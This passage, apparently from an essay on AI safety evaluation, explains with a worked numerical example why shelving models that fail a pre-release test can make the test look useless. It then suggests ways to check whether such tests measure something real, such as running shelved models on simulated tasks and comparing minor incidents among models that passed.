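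The same effect can make a good test look useless. Suppose developers test 100 models and 10 fail. If released, each model that failed would have a 20% chance of causing a serious incident in its first year, and each model that passed would have a 2% chance. If the developers released all 100, they could expect 2 serious incidents from the models that failed and 1.8 from those that passed. If they shelved the 10 that failed, they could expect only the 1.8. A later inquiry would find that no serious incident had ever followed a failed test, even though shelving those models had cut the expected number of incidents by more than half.

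Developers can partly get around this. They can keep running a shelved model in isolation, on simulated tasks like those it would have met in use, and see whether its failures grow worse. They can also check whether released models that barely passed the test cause more minor incidents than those that passed easily, as they should if the test measures something real. Minor incidents are common enough to compare in this way. Outside researchers could do the second check too, but only if companies published the scores of the models that passed.
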